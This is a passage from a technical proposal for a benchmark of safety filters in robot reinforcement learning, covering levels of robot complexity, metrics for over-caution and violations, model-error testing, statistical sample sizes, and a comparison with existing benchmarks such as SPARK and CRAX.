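| 1 | Point that accelerates in a plane | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | Box that can also turn | 6 | 3 | Yes, on a coarse grid |
| 3 | Box with a two-joint arm | 10 | 5 | No |
| 4 | Box with a three-joint waist and two seven-joint arms | 40 | 20 | No |
| 5 | Humanoid, with 12 leg joints instead of the box | about 70 | 29 | No |

The choice of levels is an inference, but there is evidence that comparing unrelated robots can mislead. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to walk. The four-legged robot had 12 action dimensions and 78 observations, compared with 6 and 18 for the two-legged walker, but it learned faster because it is more stable.

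The step from level 4 to level 5 has the same problem, since it adds the risk of falling as well as nine action dimensions. An extra version of the humanoid could hang from a frame that prevents falls. Comparing this version with the free-standing robot would show how much of the difficulty comes from balance.

Each added joint must also affect the constraint. Suppose a cart is at position 0.6 with speed 0.6, and its arm reaches 0.2 ahead of it. The tip of the arm must stay below position 1. The cart's acceleration a and the arm's extension acceleration b can each range from −1 to 1. Over the next 0.1 time units, the pair is safe only if a + b is at most about 1.3. Full acceleration of the cart is therefore safe if b is 0 but unsafe if b is 1, so a filter can't check the two accelerations separately.

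Dulac-Arnold and colleagues raised the dimension in an easier way, by padding the observations with random numbers unrelated to the robot. On three of their four tasks, the learning algorithms still reached their best performance, although the padding sometimes slowed them slightly.

This tests less because the padding z changes neither the harm h(s) nor the next state f(s, a). The feasible set of the padded system is

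F × Z,

which means any feasible s combined with any z, and the safe action set is still Safe(s). A filter that ignores z loses nothing. Padding therefore tests whether a neural network can learn to ignore noise, but the safety problem stays the same size. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues left dummy actions to future work. Those would have the same weakness, because projection could leave every dummy action unchanged.

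### Measuring over-caution

The test must measure how many safe options a method rejects as well as its safety rate, because a robot that never moves has a perfect safety rate in a static room. Counting rejected safe options requires the exact feasible set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the computing time for this set grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the first two levels have to be small. At level 2, a grid with 30 points per variable has 729 million cells. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of cells, the set would take about 40 hours to compute at the speed of Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor calculations.

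Wang and colleagues measured over-caution this way for their race car. They counted false-safe states, which a method accepts but the exact set excludes, and false-unsafe states, which a method rejects although they are safe. They then ran each method as a filter and recorded the safety rate and the number of gates the car passed. The learned safe sets were somewhat too small, but with filters based on them, the car stayed safe and passed many gates.

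The cart shows why the safety rate alone is not enough. A barrier that caps the cart's speed at the remaining distance keeps it safe when it is within one unit of the limit. But the barrier also rejects 47% of the feasible states in that range in which the cart is moving towards the limit. A perfect filter would have the same safety rate and reject none of them.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters on a point that accelerates in a plane, as at level 1. Model predictive shielding and a barrier built from a backup controller rejected many states from which the point could have safely continued for a while before switching to the backup. The third filter, gatekeeper, searches for a suitable time to switch and accepted a visibly larger region. The paper shows these regions for one starting velocity. Counting false-unsafe states over the whole feasible set would quantify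 the difference between the filters.

From level 3 upwards, the methods' results can provide a partial answer. If any method stays safe from a given start under a given series of pushes, that start is feasible, and every other method's failure from it was avoidable. Zhang and colleagues separate out the starts from which all their methods failed, without claiming that these were infeasible. Counting each method's avoidable failures would extend their approach. A slow offline search for safe paths could identify more feasible starts.

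### The same knowledge within each group

Methods should compete only with others that receive the same safety knowledge:

| Group | What each method receives | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No prior knowledge | Sensor readings and a cost signal from the test robot | Cost-constrained methods, Dawood and colleagues' scaling |
| Simulator | Practice in a simulator before the test | FAITH, the look-ahead filter of Oh and colleagues |
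| Reduced-order model | A simple motion model and recorded tracking errors | SHIELD, CBF-RL |
| Full model | Equations of motion with bounds on their error | Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, predictive safety filters, Stolz and colleagues' masks |

The four groups are an inference based partly on comparisons between methods that used different kinds of knowledge, such as Oh and colleagues' comparison of their look-ahead filter with Constrained Policy Optimization. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a learned filter with a predictive filter that has a model of the system, so any gap between them partly reflects the value of the model. Krasowski and colleagues avoided this problem by giving replacement, projection and masking the same safe set.

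Each group also needs a simple baseline that uses all the information given to the methods in that group. For methods given a reduced-order model, this could be a filter that brakes whenever the stopping distance gets too long. If a complicated method can't beat the baseline, its results are due mainly to the information it received.

Training conditions have to match too, so every policy should train through its own filter, unlike in FAITH's comparison with the barrier.

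Every method in a group should also be tuned by the same rule, and two existing studies use reasonable ones. In *SPARK*, a benchmark for safety filters on a simulated humanoid, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried about 120 parameter values for each filter. Zhang and colleagues picked the safest of three late versions of each trained method, using episodes separate from those in the final test.

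### Testing with a wrong model

The organisers should tell the full-model group how large the model's error can be, but not what it is. They can then vary the error from zero to beyond the stated bound, for instance by adding mass to the trunk, weakening the motors or delaying the sensors. Under a hard guarantee, no violations should occur within the bound, so even one would mean there is a mistake in the proof, the program or the stated assumptions. Beyond the bound, the guarantee no longer applies, and the test would measure how quickly violations increase. The organisers should test the other groups under the same changes.

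Such errors are realistic. Muraccioli and colleagues found one in the mass of their humanoid. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delayed actions and observations by up to 20 steps, and performance fell as the delay grew. Rao and colleagues added an opponent that tried either to cause a violation or to stop the robot from making progress.

Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, changed the conditions of one SPARK task, which changed how five safety filters ranked. With 5 obstacles, four of the filters had no collisions. With 15, a control barrier function had the fewest time steps in collision, 35. With 30, it had 106, while a sliding-mode filter, which pushes the robot back whenever it crosses the safety boundary, had 96. A filter based on repulsive forces had the most collisions in the original test but the fewest when obstacle readings arrived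 late.

These results suggest that a single condition is not enough to rank filters, but they are preliminary. Three of the five filters had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, so chance differences between the layouts may have affected the ranking. Ghosh and colleagues used three random seeds in their main comparison because a single run often took several hours.

### What to record

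The test should report six results for each method, at each level and for each size of model error:

| Result | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Violations during training | Number and share of episodes with any violation, with pre-training listed separately |
| Violations after training | Share of test episodes with any violation |
| Return retained | Return compared with that of a reference policy |
| Intervention rate | Share of steps on which the filter changes the action by more than a small threshold |
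| Harm from infeasible starts | Average peak of h(s), compared with the lowest possible peak where it is known |
| Decision time | Slowest decisions compared with the control period |

Violations during training need their own row because a policy that is safe at the end of training may have been unsafe earlier. Tomilin and colleagues examined four algorithms throughout training on the easiest version of Humanoid Velocity. All four finished within the cost budget, but three had exceeded it earlier.

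FAITH retained 97% of the unfiltered policy's return in Walking-Avoid and 65% in Push-Avoid. A plain percentage doesn't work on the cart, where returns are negative. There, the test could use

(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the method's return, R₀ the return of a simple safe policy such as braking to a stop, and R* the best safe return. The exact value of R* is available only at the lower levels. At the higher levels, the best return among the safe methods would have to replace it, so scores could change when a better method appeared.

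Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that a learned controller may come to rely on the system that monitors it. The intervention rate can reveal this. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the rate with a threshold, as in the table, and also reports how often the filter had to relax its safety condition. Counting relaxations is useful for any filter that solves an optimisation problem. Ghosh and colleagues saw repeated "No Solution" messages but did not count them, so they can't say how many collisions came from conflicting constraints. For masks, which make no separate correction, the test could report the size of the safe action set instead.

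At 50 Hz, a robot needs a new action every 20 milliseconds, and sensing and the policy use part of that time. A filter's average decision time can hide missed deadlines. A filter that usually takes 5 milliseconds but needs 30 on one step in a thousand will miss one about every 20 seconds. Because a robot can't pause for a late action as an ordinary simulation can, the simulator should keep applying the previous command until the new one arrives. This rule is an inference, but the experiments with delayed actions show why it could matter.

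### How many episodes and training runs

As in the statistical check of learned safe sets, a method needs about 3,000 violation-free episodes to support a violation rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, ruling out a rate of p takes

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

independent episodes without a violation, which is 2,995 for p = 0.001. One violation raises the requirement to about 4,700 episodes, and two raise it to about 6,300. Zhang and colleagues had two failures in 4,096 episodes on Walking-Avoid, so the true failure rate could still be 0.15%. The organisers should fix the number of episodes in advance, because otherwise a team could stop as soon as its result looked good.

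Most tests of safety filters are much smaller:

| Test | Episodes | Violation rate still possible if all were clean |
|---|---|---|
| *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters*, final check of three training runs | 30 | 9.5% |
| *SPARK*, success rate on one task | 60 | 4.9% |
| *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters*, one setting | 100 | 3.0% |
| Proposed test | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Sun and colleagues describe 50 test settings, but their published success rates are all multiples of 1/60, so the table uses 60.

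Each episode must have a separately drawn starting state and disturbances. Three thousand time steps from one walk do not count as 3,000 episodes, because each step depends on the one before. The organisers should give every method the same set of starting states and disturbances, and publish the result of every episode so that others can make paired comparisons.

Results from these episodes apply only to the policy that ran them, and training the same method again can produce a much better or worse policy. Tomilin and colleagues trained each of CRAX's eight algorithms 20 times on the easiest version of every task and calculated how the 95% confidence interval for the final score depends on the number of runs. On average, the interval extended above and below the mean by about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. Runs beyond the fifth narrowed it less.

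Results from a few runs can also look more certain than they are. On two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower with 3 runs than with 20 because the first three happened to agree. Even with 10 runs, the interval's half-width was about 30% on the hardest tasks and about 5% on the easiest. None of the algorithms constrained individual actions, so applying these numbers to safety filters is an inference.

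Ten training runs per method would be a reasonable minimum, with 3,000 test episodes for each. Even if all ten are safe, the true share of unsafe training runs could be as high as 26%. The test could therefore provide much stronger support for a claim about a particular trained controller than for a claim that the method always produces safe ones.

### What existing benchmarks provide

SPARK comes closest to the upper levels of the design. Its fixed version of the Unitree G1 humanoid has 17 degrees of freedom in the arms and waist. The mobile version adds three for moving and turning the whole body, in place of the robot's 12 leg joints. The hands have to reach their goals while every part of the body avoids the other parts and 10 or 50 stationary or moving obstacles, so each added joint affects the constraint.

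No filter was best on every task. With 50 moving obstacles, a control barrier function tied for the highest success rate on the mobile robot, at 85% of episodes. On the fixed robot, it succeeded in only 48%, while the sliding-mode filter reached 95%.

SPARK's main limitation is that its filters assume the robot can reach any commanded velocity immediately. Under this assumption, a robot that isn't touching a stationary obstacle can always stay safe by stopping, even when a real robot couldn't brake in time. SPARK tests many joints and constraints at once, but it leaves out momentum and balance. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the velocity assumption and also write that SPARK can't yet distinguish an unavoidable collision from a filter's failure to find a safe path.

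CRAX could be used to test a method on the same task with different robots, since its Goal task accepts robots with 2, 8, 12 and 17 action dimensions. The main comparison used only the smallest. For hazards that the robot can pass through, the cost depends on a single distance between the robot and the hazard, so it may not reflect an arm that reaches into the hazard. The Real-World RL Suite, by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, includes a humanoid with 21 action dimensions and, unlike CRAX's humanoid tasks, treats failure to stay upright as a violation.

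The following table compares the benchmarks with the proposed design:

| Requirement | SPARK | CRAX | Safety-Gymnasium | safe-control-gym | Real-World RL Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task at rising dimension | Partly, 17 and 20 | Partly, 2 to 17 | Partly, on speed limits | Partly, small systems only | Partly, walking with 6 to 21 |
| Exact feasible set | No | Not supplied | Not supplied | Not supplied, but small enough to compute | No |
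| Same model for all methods | Yes | No model | No model | Yes | No model |
| Varied mismatch | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Violations during training | No training | Only costs above the budget | Yes, as costs | Yes | Yes, for each limit |
| Harm from infeasible starts | No | No | No | No | No |
| Decision time against control period | No | No | No | No | No, but it can delay actions |

The new test could start with SPARK's robot and collision checks, then add momentum, legs and learned policies. This would be practical because SPARK's filters already share one model and its parts are interchangeable.

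### Cost, simulators and different applications

The most practical objection is the computing time. Testing three methods from each of four groups at five levels, with ten training runs per method at each level, takes 600 runs, even if the organisers vary the model error only after training. At CRAX's peak simulation speed for a humanoid, 500 million steps take about 25 minutes, so 600 runs of that length would take around ten days on one graphics processor. Tomilin and colleagues completed their full evaluation in two weeks and estimate that it would have taken nearly a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

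But those speeds don't include a filter. At the speed of Yun and colleagues' quadrotor filter, filtering 500 million decisions would take three and a half days of processor time per run, and longer for a humanoid. Many processors could share the work. The test could also use far fewer training steps. That would be more realistic, since a physical robot acting 50 times a second would need 116 days for 500 million. If money is short, dropping methods or levels would weaken the test less than cutting each method to two training runs.

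A second objection is that the test relies on simulators. Three thousand episodes without a violation show that a method is safe under the simulated disturbances, but real contacts and sensors may behave differently. CRAX's physics engine doesn't yet support some types of collision. Using one physics engine for training and another for testing would help, but both could contain the same error.

Repeating the whole test on hardware would be difficult. Even at 20 seconds each, 3,000 episodes would take about 17 hours, not counting resets, repairs or falls. A shorter hardware test could check the assumptions instead. In one hour at 50 Hz, a robot provides 180,000 measurements of the difference between predicted and actual motion. Although neighbouring measurements are not independent, they could still show that a stated error bound is too small, but not prove that it holds in every situation.

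The third objection is that safety depends too much on the application for a common test to be useful. Sun and colleagues argue that a single safe controller for every robot, task and environment may be impossible, because a change in any one of them can require a new design. What counts as harm also varies. Zhang and colleagues accept a fall if it protects the person nearby, but for a robot carrying hot liquid, a fall could be the worst outcome.

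This is a good reason not to treat one overall score as a safety certificate, but a weaker reason not to measure how over-caution, violations and decision time change as a robot gains joints. The organisers could run the top level under two definitions of harm, one that counts only entering the protected region and one that also counts falling. If the methods ranked differently under the two definitions, an engineer would know that the choice of method depends on the application. Running the same methods at every level could also directly test Krasowski and colleagues' argument that results transfer from small systems.
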